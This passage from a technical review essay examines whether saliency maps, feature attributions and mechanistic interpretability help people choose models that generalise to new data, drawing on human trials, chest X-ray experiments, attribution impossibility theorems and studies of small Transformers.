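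To use the maps, a person had to know those rules. Suppose a photograph shows a car beside a tree, and no bus. The car detector wrongly predicts a bus, so its map highlights the car. The bus detector correctly predicts no bus, so its map highlights the tree. A person who knows the rules can infer the predictions from the maps and choose the bus detector. Someone who instead assumes that a good model relies on vehicles will choose the car detector, because the bus detector seems to rely on the tree.

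One participant worked out most of the rules and chose the bus detector whenever the other model's map highlighted a car. Others described seeing horizontal smears, or smooth lines and odd shapes, in the maps. A short lesson on how to read the maps might have raised accuracy a lot, but the trial did not test this.

The oracle maps may have helped people to describe the models. Five of the 12 people who saw them (41.7%) mentioned that one model gave false alarms on cars or other vehicles, compared with one of the six who saw no maps (16.7%) and three of the 24 who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM (12.5%). Im and colleagues suggest that other participants may have noticed this without thinking it important. But the groups were so small that a gap this large between people who saw oracle maps and people who saw none would arise about 31% of the time even if the maps made no difference.

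A second task gave clearer evidence that maps can distract people. The same participants predicted whether the bus detector would change its answer after part of a photograph was blurred. In the examples, blurring never changed a "no bus or train" prediction. Five of the six people without maps mentioned this pattern, but only three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM did, a gap that chance would produce about 0.2% of the time. The maps did not measurably reduce accuracy, which was 58% to 65% with them and 57% without.

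The group without maps also had a good way to answer the deployment questions, by counting errors. One member did this for the 32 examples. The better model missed one bus or train in 16 and gave six false alarms in 16, while the worse model missed seven and gave eight, so the better model got 25 photographs right against 17. With such a count, a saliency map adds little to the choice of which model to deploy. The count helps less with the 12 questions about single photographs. Those questions made up most of the reported accuracy, so the trial only partly measured the deployment decision.

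### Models that make identical predictions

Selvaraju and colleagues removed this source of information in their own trial by choosing photographs that two older networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, had both classified correctly. For each photograph, 54 Mechanical Turk workers saw a map from each network and rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to +2 (clearly VGG-16). The average rating was 1.27 with a sharper variant of Grad-CAM and 1.00 with an older gradient method. VGG-16 was the better network, scoring 79.1 on the standard accuracy measure for that dataset against 69.2 for AlexNet.

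No group worked without maps, but such a group would have had no basis for a preference, so its average should have been close to zero. The maps therefore gave the workers some information about which network was better. A developer would rarely need that information, because they can see a ten-point gap in the validation scores.

A more recent trial of this kind produced weaker results for LIME. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, asked 60 people from outside AI to pick the most accurate of three classifiers from their explanations on five images, where all three made identical predictions. The classifiers' accuracies were far apart, at 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%. Only about five of the participants spent 15 minutes reading about LIME and its explanations on their own. They chose correctly 36% of the time before reading and 32% after, while guessing would be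 right a third of the time. With so few people, a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. But the images should have made the task easy, because Zhang and colleagues had picked ones on which the more accurate models had more reasonable explanations. Grad-CAM led to the most correct choices of the four methods they tested.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students saw maps from three differently trained models and rated how much they trusted the classification and whether the map gave enough information to understand it. These ratings can't show whether maps help people choose the better classifier, since a tidy map can lead someone to trust a bad model.

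### Belief bias

People may also choose the right model without learning much from its explanation. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) attribute some of the earlier successes to belief bias, the tendency to judge a statement by one's existing beliefs instead of its logic. For example, "all birds are animals, and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" is valid but has a false premise. People reject it more often than the same argument about cats, whose conclusion is true. In the newsgroup trial, participants could have chosen the better classifier using only their existing ideas about religion.

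González and colleagues tested this with models that answer questions about a short passage from Wikipedia. The high model was BERT, a widely used language model, trained for this task. The medium model was a smaller version that scored about 20 points lower on F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale of 0 to 100. The low model had learned to find the question's last word and answer with its first occurrence in the passage.

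In each comparison, participants saw highlights of the ten or so words that most influenced each of two models, then chose the model they expected to perform better. The highlights came from either plain gradients or integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path from a blank reference input to the real one. Each of the 48 participants judged 30 examples.

| Models compared | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
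|---|---|---|
| High and low | 89% correct | 95% correct |
| High and medium | 85% correct | 52% correct |

People reliably recognised the low model with either method. With the medium model, people using integrated gradients were close to guessing, even though a gap of 20 points is still large. González and colleagues suggest that the task became harder because both models now behaved roughly as people expect, so belief bias was no longer enough to tell them apart. In this comparison, participants complained about irrelevant highlighted words in about half of their comments on integrated gradients and about 15% of their comments on plain gradients.

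The type of highlight must have mattered as well as belief bias, because people who saw plain gradients for the same two models still chose correctly 85% of the time. Integrated gradients may have been the more faithful method, and both models may really have used words that look irrelevant. In that case, an expert might have learned more from the integrated gradients than the crowd workers did.

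Some participants said they rejected a model because it had not highlighted the right answer, or because it had highlighted no names when the question asked for one. They were treating the highlights as a rough version of the model's answer. Showing them both models' actual answers would have been simpler and might have worked as well, but the trial did not test this because every group saw explanations.

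González and colleagues included a no-explanation group in a separate test, in which people had to predict the model's answer. For the low model, people without explanations predicted correctly only 16% of the time. They gave the true answer 48% of the time, even though they saw the model's answer after every question and could have worked out its rule. Prediction accuracy was 58% with integrated gradients and 69% with plain gradients. This is a large improvement over a proper baseline, though some of it probably came from highlights that included the answer. For the high model, integrated gradients did slightly better than plain gradients (84% to 79%), so the ranking of the methods again depended on the model. A method that does better in a trial with only one pair of models may therefore do worse with another pair.

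### Placebo explanations

Participants in a group without explanations also have less to look at than those in the other groups, so they may pay less attention. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) dealt with this by giving one group a placebo, a chart of random numbers that looked just like a real explanation. The models predicted the nightly price of Airbnb listings from a table of features, so the explanations were bar charts instead of saliency maps.

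Each of the 796 Mechanical Turk workers compared two models ten times and said which would be more accurate on new listings. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The Los Angeles models scored higher in validation, but Dinu and colleagues tested both on New York listings, where the New York models did better. Some workers saw the weights of ridge or lasso regression, two simple linear models. Others saw SHAP values, estimates of Shapley values, for a more complex model. The smaller table had 19 numerical features, and the larger one had eight more, mostly categories such as room type.

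| Explanation | Correct choices, smaller table | Correct choices, larger table | Gap in test accuracy, smaller table | Gap in test accuracy, larger table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 49.5% | 60.2% | | |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Workers shown random numbers as a placebo chose the right model 60.2% of the time with the larger table. The screen also displayed each model's error on the current listing, and Dinu and colleagues suspect that workers simply chose the model with the smaller error. The instructions warned against relying on this, but it would have given the right answer for five of the ten listings with the smaller table and six of the ten with the larger one, almost exactly the placebo group's scores. Without the placebo group, a score of 60% might have been taken as evidence that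 an explanation helped modestly.

On the larger table, SHAP scored about 9 points above that baseline, and ridge regression scored more than 13 points below it. Each cell had roughly 1,000 answers, so sampling error is unlikely to explain either difference. The ridge regression result is consistent with one in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), where people had to predict an image classifier's output. They did worse with maps that marked visually striking regions, regardless of what the classifier had used, than with no maps.

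SHAP's advantage is harder to interpret because its two models also differed the most in accuracy. On the larger table, the gap in test accuracy was 0.36, against about 0.15 for the ridge and lasso pairs, so workers may have done better with SHAP because the worse model was more obviously bad. On the smaller table, the ridge and lasso pairs differed by only about 0.01, so choosing the worse model would have made almost no difference to accuracy.

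## Whether the model with the more sensible saliency map generalises better

People who choose between models by their saliency maps usually assume that a model will generalise better if its map highlights the areas an expert would look at. A radiologist, for example, would trust a classifier for enlarged hearts more if its map highlighted the heart than if it highlighted a shoulder. The human trials tested only whether people could use explanations to pick the best of two or three models. To test the assumption itself, researchers can check whether models with more sensible maps generalise better across a large set of models, which doesn't require participants.

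### Models that tie in validation

If models with more sensible saliency maps did generalise better, the maps would be useful for choosing between models, because validation accuracy often isn't enough. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. These models can behave very differently on data from other sources.

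Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, were trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, differing only in the random seed, which fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. Their accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease, which also differed only in their seed, varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set.

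D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a shortcut raises accuracy on the training source. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they consider cancerous, so the most accurate classifier on those photographs will use the ink. With underspecification, a model that avoids the shortcut would score just as well, but nothing in the data favours it. The two factory models, one of which sorted parts by shape and the other by tag, are an example of underspecification.

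*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) produced such ties deliberately. It trained sets of tumour classifiers on tissue images from several hospitals, with a penalty that pushed each classifier to rely on different features. Accuracy at the training hospitals did not predict accuracy at new ones. The best of 12 classifiers reached 81.6% at the test hospitals, against 68.4% for ordinary training, but Teney and colleagues needed labels from those hospitals to identify it.

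They mention that experts could instead inspect the features each model relies on, but they did not test this. They did test a small labelled sample from the place of deployment, the baseline that the newsgroup trial lacked. They set aside 1% of the labelled images from the test hospitals, fewer than 1,000, and the classifiers' accuracy on that sample had a correlation of 0.9987 with their accuracy on the test set. The classifiers' accuracies were far apart, which makes a high correlation easier to get, so a sample of this size might not separate two models with similar accuracy.

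### One cross or two

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) initially believed the assumption and tested it directly in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. Each image had a mask marking the region that should decide the answer. They selected the most highlighted pixels in the saliency map, as many as there were in the mask, and measured the overlap using intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the mask has 100 pixels and 50 of the 100 most highlighted pixels fall inside it, the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33.

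They set this overlap against the classifier's AUC on test images, which is its AUROC for separating positive images from negative ones.

In the first task, the classifier had to tell whether an artificial image contained one cross or two. Every training image also had a small box in a bottom corner, on the right if there were two crosses and on the left if there was one. Viviano and colleagues reversed the corners in the validation and test images, so a classifier that relied on the box would get every test image wrong and have an AUC of 0.

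They trained an ordinary classifier and five variants that used the masks. One variant, GradMask, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

L = L_class + λ · ‖(1 − m) · ∂|ŷ₀ − ŷ₁|/∂x‖₂

Here m is 1 for pixels inside the mask and 0 for pixels outside, ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the scores for the two classes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows whenever a small change to a pixel outside the mask would change the gap between the scores. An older variant, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), penalises a similar gradient, and both act on the saliency map itself.

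Two other variants act on the network's internal activity. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalises any difference that this makes to a late layer, o:

L = L_class + λ · ‖o(x_shuffled) − o(x)‖₂

The adversarial variant has a similar aim. It trains a second network to detect from the classifier's internal activity whether the background is shuffled, while the classifier learns to prevent this. The simplest variant, Masked, trains on the shuffled images without a penalty.

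The ordinary classifier relied on the box and had an AUC of 0. ActDiff and the adversarial variant learned to count crosses. GradMask and RRR avoided relying on the box, but their training was unstable and they never performed as well. In all four variants the saliency maps moved away from the box, and training runs with higher overlap tended to have a higher AUC. Masked was an exception because it generalised well even though its maps still highlighted the box. Its training images contained no intact boxes, so it could not have learned which corner corresponded to which answer.

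### Two chest X-ray tasks

Viviano and colleagues then built two similar tasks from real chest X-rays. The first was to detect an enlarged heart in images from two collections, PadChest and NIH. In the training set, 90% of the patients with the condition came from PadChest and 10% from NIH, and the test set reversed these proportions. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, because earlier classifiers for these collections had relied on the shoulder. The second task was to detect pneumonia, and the confounder was the view, meaning whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The masks for this task were boxes around the affected parts of the lungs.

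The table gives averages over ten training runs, with the overlap calculated from integrated gradients.

| Training method | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
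| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The pneumonia results contradict the assumption that the model with the more sensible saliency map generalises better. ActDiff had the highest AUC but the lowest overlap, while GradMask tied for the highest overlap and did no better than guessing. With plain gradients instead of integrated gradients, GradMask's overlap was 0.17 and ActDiff's was 0.08, so anyone who chose between these two by their maps would have picked GradMask.

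The heart results are less clear. ActDiff had the highest overlap and did slightly better than the ordinary classifier, though Masked and GradMask did better still. Across the six averages, the correlation between overlap and AUC is about 0.5 for the heart task and −0.1 for pneumonia, but six points are too few to distinguish either from zero. Viviano and colleagues also plotted every training run separately and did not find the positive correlation on the X-rays that they had found on the crosses.

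One of their comparisons supports the assumption. They also trained ordinary classifiers on X-rays where the disease had no link to the collection or the view. For the enlarged heart, these classifiers had an AUC of 0.93 and an overlap of 0.42, against 0.70 and 0.33 for those trained with the spurious correlation. For pneumonia, the figures were 0.76 and 0.10, against 0.20 and 0.05. Choosing the classifier with the higher overlap would therefore have picked the better one in both tasks, although each classifier was evaluated on its own test images. Saliency maps may carry some information about a severe shortcut in ordinary models but lose it once developers train models to have sensible maps. GradMask rewards a model for small gradients outside the mask, which the model can achieve while still relying on the confounder.

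A model may also use a confounder that lies inside the mask, such as the scanner contrast in the hospital example. In the pneumonia data, when disease and view were linked, the average images of sick and healthy patients differed in the lungs as well as the shoulders and torso, so a classifier could recognise the view from the lungs alone. *Signal or noise?*, a study of classifiers for heart traces, gives a similar example, in which a highlight on one wave could mean that the classifier used the wave's height, its shape or the interval that it ends.

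A good model can also have a map that looks wrong. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise, and a second records only the noise. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second gets a large negative attribution even though it has no link to the label by itself. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and plain gradients all give weight to suppressors. An expert might therefore reject an X-ray classifier because its map highlights the corner of the film, even if the model uses the corner only to correct for exposure.

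These two tasks used small datasets and extreme shifts, and Viviano and colleagues warn that a relationship may still exist in other settings. A circle that only excludes the edges is also a crude substitute for a radiologist's judgement about the heart. But their result casts doubt on treating saliency outside the expected anatomy as a sign of poor generalisation, as researchers have done in work on shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers and elsewhere.

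Viviano and colleagues also used a check that didn't depend on an explanation method. They chose the strength of each penalty using validation images with the spurious correlation reversed. When they repeated the training with validation images that had the same 90% link as the training images, the ordinary heart classifier had an AUC of 0.96 in validation and 0.64 on the test images. Masked had the lowest validation AUC of the six methods, 0.93, and the highest test AUC, 0.78. They recommend taking validation data from a different environment, and point out that developers can do this without knowing exactly what the confounder is.

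### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Some attribution methods have a more basic limitation. Integrated gradients, one of the two methods in the question-answering trial, gives feature j of an input x the following attribution, where b is the reference input:

IG_j = (x_j − b_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (b + α(x − b)) dα

These attributions sum to f(x) − f(b), the difference in output between the input and the reference. Methods with this property are called complete. Users like completeness because the attributions account for the whole output, but it makes them depend on the model's behaviour along the path from the reference to x, which may be quite different from its behaviour near x.

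Suppose two models have a single feature, with f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x², and the reference is 0 and the input is 1. The gradient of f is always 1, so its attribution is 1. The gradient of g is 3 − 4x, so its attribution is ∫₀¹ (3 − 4α) dα = 1. Both models also output 1 at this input, so neither the prediction nor the attribution distinguishes them. But if x rises to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 while g, which peaks at x = 0.75, falls to 0.88. Any complete method with this reference would give both models the same attribution, because it must assign the whole change in output between the reference and the input to the only feature, and that change is 1 for both.

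*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem applies to any method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature gets the attribution that its function would get alone.

Their main theorem describes a guessing game. Fix an input, a feature, and an interval around that feature's value. Choose two ways in which the output might behave inside the interval, such as rising or falling. A user sees only the attributions for that input and guesses which behaviour the model has. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct guess over all models with the first behaviour, and let sensitivity be the same for the second. Then:

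specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the attributions and flips a coin gets 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

The proof constructs a model with any chosen behaviour inside the interval by changing the function only outside it. The attribution depends on the reference as well as the input, so a suitable change can produce any attribution, and the user can't infer the behaviour inside the interval from the attribution. This requires the reference to lie at least partly outside the interval and the class of models to be flexible enough to include the changed functions. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough.

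The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that ordinarily trained models will mislead anyone. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image results matter less for saliency maps, because the features were single pixels and people read a map by its regions.

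### What the theorems leave open

If a model is linear, most attribution methods recover its behaviour exactly. The factory models were linear, which partly explains why the interventional attributions separated them so cleanly. By definition, the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input. The theorems also don't cover predictions from a model's internal mechanisms, or LIME and Grad-CAM, whose outputs need not add up to the difference from a reference. They apply to attributions for one input, so many attributions together might still reveal something that no single one can.

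The theorems can't fully explain the X-ray results either. Viviano and colleagues measured overlap with integrated gradients, plain gradients and occlusion, which blanks out one patch at a time. Overlap was a poor guide to AUC with all three, even though plain gradients and occlusion are not complete methods.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead changing the feature directly and running the model again. Suppose a developer wants to know whether ten pixels of a watermark affect a model's output, and the output can't change faster than the pixels do. They calculate that about 20,000 runs give an over 90% chance of detecting a 1% change in output when the pixels vary by up to 5%, with no false alarms. Their formula for a single pixel gives a 92% chance after five runs. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so the method is better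 for testing a specific suspicion than for an open search. An attribution might still help by suggesting which features to vary.

### Similar accuracy, different attributions

Even when two models are about equally accurate and make the same predictions, their attributions often differ. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and one linear model on each of 24 datasets. Their average accuracies ranged from 79.2% for the linear model to 82.7% for the best tree model. Thackshanaramana then compared the SHAP values of every pair of models on the test inputs for which all five predicted the same label (about 68% of them), making 93,510 comparisons.

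The measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if both models put the features in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. It averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the linear one, and was below 0.5 in 35.4% of all comparisons. A separate test included neural networks.

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Comparisons below 0.5 |
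|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Tree and neural | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to the class of model, since trees can represent interactions between features and linear models cannot. This doesn't explain the neural networks well, because two networks disagreed almost as often as models of different classes. In *Signal or noise?*, accurate networks that differed only in their random seed also disagreed, with an average correlation of 0.52 between their attributions for heart traces.

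The gap between trees and the linear model may also be partly an artefact. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP for the linear model, and these algorithms can treat correlated features differently. With LIME, which explains every model in the same way, the gap in average correlation fell from 0.26 to 0.08 on the five datasets tested. But LIME's linear approximation could also have hidden some real differences.

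A controlled experiment on 20 of the datasets has a different weakness. Pairs of XGBoost models, a type of tree model, had a correlation of exactly 1.000 when only their seeds differed, probably because XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling and changing the seed produced the same model twice. XGBoost and the linear model had a correlation of 0.369, which is more fairly compared with the 0.68 between different tree models.

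Models of similar accuracy often have different attributions, so a difference between two models' attributions is weak evidence that one of them is worse. It can still reflect a real difference in how the models behave. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* describes a rule that two networks with equal outputs for every possible input should get identical attributions. Exact Shapley values follow this rule if they are computed with the same background data. If two models' values then differ, the models must give different outputs for some inputs, perhaps only ones missing from the validation data. Thackshanaramana did not test the models on data from a new source, so the study can't show whether the attributions predicted which model would do better on such data.

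In a census dataset used to predict income, the linear model's most important features were education, sex and age, while XGBoost's were marital status, relationship and occupation. At least one of the top three features differed for 99.5% of the 200 people examined. A developer worried about reliance on sex could change the recorded sex in each row and count how often each model's prediction changes. But marital status and relationship may also indicate a person's sex, so XGBoost could pass that test and still treat men and women differently. Comparing its error rates for the two groups would be a better check and doesn't need an attribution.

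## Predicting behaviour on new data from a model's internal workings

The attributions discussed so far mostly relate a model's output to its input. Researchers can also study the model's internal workings, and two experiments used these to predict behaviour on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) predicted which rule each of several hundred small models would follow, which is relevant to choosing between models. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a language model's answer to a single prompt was correct. Both predictions did clearly better than chance, but simpler checks could have predicted much of the same behaviour.

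### Attention patterns and interventions

Both experiments used Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A Transformer splits text into tokens (words, parts of words or single symbols) and keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each one. Its layers update these lists in turn. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens. For every token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much each of those tokens contributes to the information the head adds. If a head gives "dog" a weight of 0.8 when updating "it", most of the information it adds comes from "dog". The weights for a whole input form the head's attention pattern.

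An attention pattern shows where a head took information from, but the model's output may not depend on that information. Researchers can test this with a causal intervention, in which they change some activations or attention weights while the model runs, leave everything else alone, and see whether the output changes. An ablation removes or flattens one part of the model's activity. An interchange intervention replaces that activity with the corresponding activity from running the model on a different input.

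### Two rules for brackets

Li and colleagues trained 270 small Transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Two rules fitted the training data equally well:

- Equal-count: the string is true if o(n) = c(n).
- Nested: the string is true if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j, so that no bracket closes before it has opened.

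| String | Equal-count | Nested | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | True | True | Training, validation |
| ((() | False | False | Training, validation |
|)( | True | False | OOD test only |

The task is deliberately underspecified. The out-of-distribution test had 1,000 strings like the one in the bottom row. Li and colleagues counted "false" as the correct answer, so a model that follows the nested rule scores 100% and one that follows the equal-count rule scores 0%.

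The models had one to three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Li and colleagues trained 15 copies with each combination of settings, varying the random seed. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy in validation, but accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) strings ranged from 0% to 100%. Sixty-six models scored exactly 0%, and 28 scored 90% or more. Another 18, all with one layer and no weight decay, judged OOD strings by the first symbol alone, answering "true" if it was an opening bracket. They can't have used this shortcut on ordinary strings, where it would mislabel half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was left over from early in training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

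Li and colleagues plotted the models by their OOD outputs and saw clusters corresponding to these three rules. They concluded that a model either follows a rule or doesn't. The results only partly support this, because three-layer models varied widely and only 53% of all the models settled at an OOD accuracy below 20% or above 80% before training ended.

### An attention pattern that predicts the rule

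The models gave their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined the attention from that marker to the brackets. In the string `())(`, the number of opening brackets minus closing ones runs 1, 0, −1, 0. The third bracket is a violation because more brackets have closed than opened by that point. A head tracks violations in a string if a single threshold separates its attention weights on violations from its weights on the other brackets. In this string, weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1 would qualify. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it tracked violations in at least 80% of the strings that contained both violations and other brackets.

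A hierarchical head found on familiar strings was a good sign that the model would follow the nested rule on new ones. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labelled most of the OOD strings "false". About a third of the models that labelled most of these strings "false" had no hierarchical head. One-layer models never had a hierarchical head and never learned the nested rule.

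Li and colleagues also compared this prediction with one that used only the training settings (depth, number of heads and weight decay). They fitted the predictors on 150 models and tested them on the other 120. In a second test, they held out all 30 models with a particular depth and weight decay. The AUROC measures how well each predictor separates models that follow the nested rule from those that don't.

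| Information used | AUROC, random split | AUROC, unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the random split, the training settings predicted the rule better than the attention patterns did. A developer who knew how earlier models with the same settings had turned out would have gained little by examining a new model's attention patterns. In the second test, the settings could hardly have done better than chance, because the 30 models had the same depth and weight decay. They differed only in their seeds and in the number of heads per layer, which had no significant effect. The 0.73 is still useful, because developers often have to choose between models that differ only in their seeds.

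An even simpler check is to run the models on a few strings like )( and read their answers. Recognising a violation requires knowing the nested rule, and anyone who knows it can quickly write such strings. The general attention statistics, such as the largest weight or the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, don't require knowing the rule, but the predictor that used them had to be trained on other models whose OOD behaviour was already known. The experiment therefore shows that in-distribution activity contains information about OOD behaviour, but in a setting where nobody would need that activity to get the information.

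In a second task, Li and colleagues analysed 79 larger models, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters, that turned English statements into questions. Two rules produced the same question for every training sentence but differ on sentences such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary to the front, which gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" The other rule moves the first auxiliary, which gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

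The sign this time was a head in the first three layers that put more than 0.2 of its attention on the main auxiliary just before the question began. The published rates imply that 45 of the 59 models with such a head favoured the hierarchical rule, compared with 8 of the 20 without one. Finding the head therefore raised the probability that a model favoured that rule only from 67%, the rate across all the models, to 76%. The AUROC was 0.76. The models differed essentially only in their seeds, so their training settings could not have predicted which rule each one favoured.

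### Prediction without faithfulness

Li and colleagues then tested whether the bracket models used the attention patterns that predicted their behaviour. They made each token attend equally to all the tokens before it in every head, and measured OOD accuracy again.

Among hierarchical heads, violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations, whereas sign-matching heads do so only if the string ends on a violation, and otherwise attend more to the other brackets. Models with either type of head on the out-of-distribution strings tended to follow the nested rule. When Li and colleagues flattened the attention, models with violation-detecting heads followed the rule less often, as expected, but models with sign-matching heads followed it more often. Sign-matching attention had therefore made models less likely to follow the rule, even though its presence predicted that they would.

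This reversal appeared when Li and colleagues classified the heads by their behaviour on OOD strings. When they classified them by their behaviour on familiar strings, the only behaviour available for the forecast, flattening tended to lower OOD accuracy for both types. The English task separates prediction from causation more clearly, because flattening the heads that Li and colleagues had identified on familiar sentences changed average OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point.

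Researchers usually test whether an explanation is faithful with interventions. The head in the English task explains nothing by that standard, but it helps predict what the model will do. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance without having to show that one causes the other. They call their position instrumentalist, meaning that they judge an interpretation by its predictions and leave open whether it describes a real mechanism.

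A correlation like this is enough for choosing between models, but not for repairing one. A developer who flattened the sign-matching heads to remove the nested rule would instead strengthen the rule. The correlation could also disappear when the training method changes, and this would not be visible in the attention pattern.

The experiment also casts doubt on interventions that use only familiar data. Flattening the attention had large effects on OOD strings but lowered validation accuracy by just 0.6% on average, which alone would suggest that the patterns hardly mattered. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup mechanisms that work only on familiar strings.

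### Finding a mechanism and checking for it

Huang and colleagues used a causal method, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. They first located the mechanism the model uses to answer familiar prompts correctly, then checked whether the same mechanism was at work on a new prompt. Unlike the attention forecast, this method requires running the model on the new input, so it can flag a doubtful answer but can't predict in advance how a model will generalise.

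In one of the tasks, indirect object identification, the model must complete a prompt such as "Alice and Bob were working at the school. Bob decided to give a book to" with the name that isn't repeated. Earlier research had found that language models work out whether the answer is the first or the second name, then copy the name in that position.

To find where the model stores the position, Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which learns a set of directions Q in the model's activations. It takes a base prompt and a source prompt and swaps only the part of the activations that lies along Q:

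r_new = (I − QᵀQ) · r_base + QᵀQ · r_source

Suppose the activations are two numbers, and the second is 1 for "first name" and −1 for "second name". If the base prompt gives (3, 1) and the source prompt gives (7, −1), replacing the base prompt's second number with the source prompt's gives (3, −1), which changes only the position. The search adjusts Q until the model's answers after such swaps match what the two-step mechanism implies. In Llama, the position was encoded at the second occurrence of the repeated name, in the middle layers.

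Now suppose the new prompt is "Carol and Dan were working at the office. Carol decided to give a ring to", and the model answers "Dan", the second name. Huang and colleagues would take the position part of the activations from this prompt and insert it while the model reads the Alice and Bob prompt. If the model had really worked out "second", it should now answer "Bob" instead of "Alice". They repeat this with k familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly and use the share of expected answers as the score:

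score = (1/k) · Σᵢ 1[answer after swap i = expected answer i]

If nine out of ten swaps give the expected name, the score is 0.9, and the method treats "Dan" as probably correct. If only five do, the model may have reached "Dan" in another way that is less likely to be reliable. Huang and colleagues call this method counterfactual simulation.

The expected answer depends on the position in the new prompt, which Huang and colleagues allow to be taken from either the prompt or the model's own answer. The choice matters when the model is wrong. If the model had mistakenly worked out the position as "first" and answered "Carol", the swap would produce "Alice". Only a check based on the prompt would catch the error, because "Alice" is consistent with the model's own answer. But anyone who can read the right position off the prompt has already solved the task and could compare the model's answer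 with the right one.

The second method, value probing, needs less computation. It trains a linear classifier to read the position from the located activations, using familiar prompts that the model answered correctly, and takes the classifier's certainty as the score. If the classifier reads "first" with 98% probability, that suggests the model's answer is correct, whereas 55% suggests it may be wrong.

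### Results on five tasks

The other four tasks were:

- Price range: say whether a price lies between two bounds.
- Cities: name the country that a city is in.
- Multiple choice: answer questions from MMLU, a benchmark of 57 subjects.
- Harry Potter: obey an instruction to pretend not to know the books, when asked which book a passage comes from.

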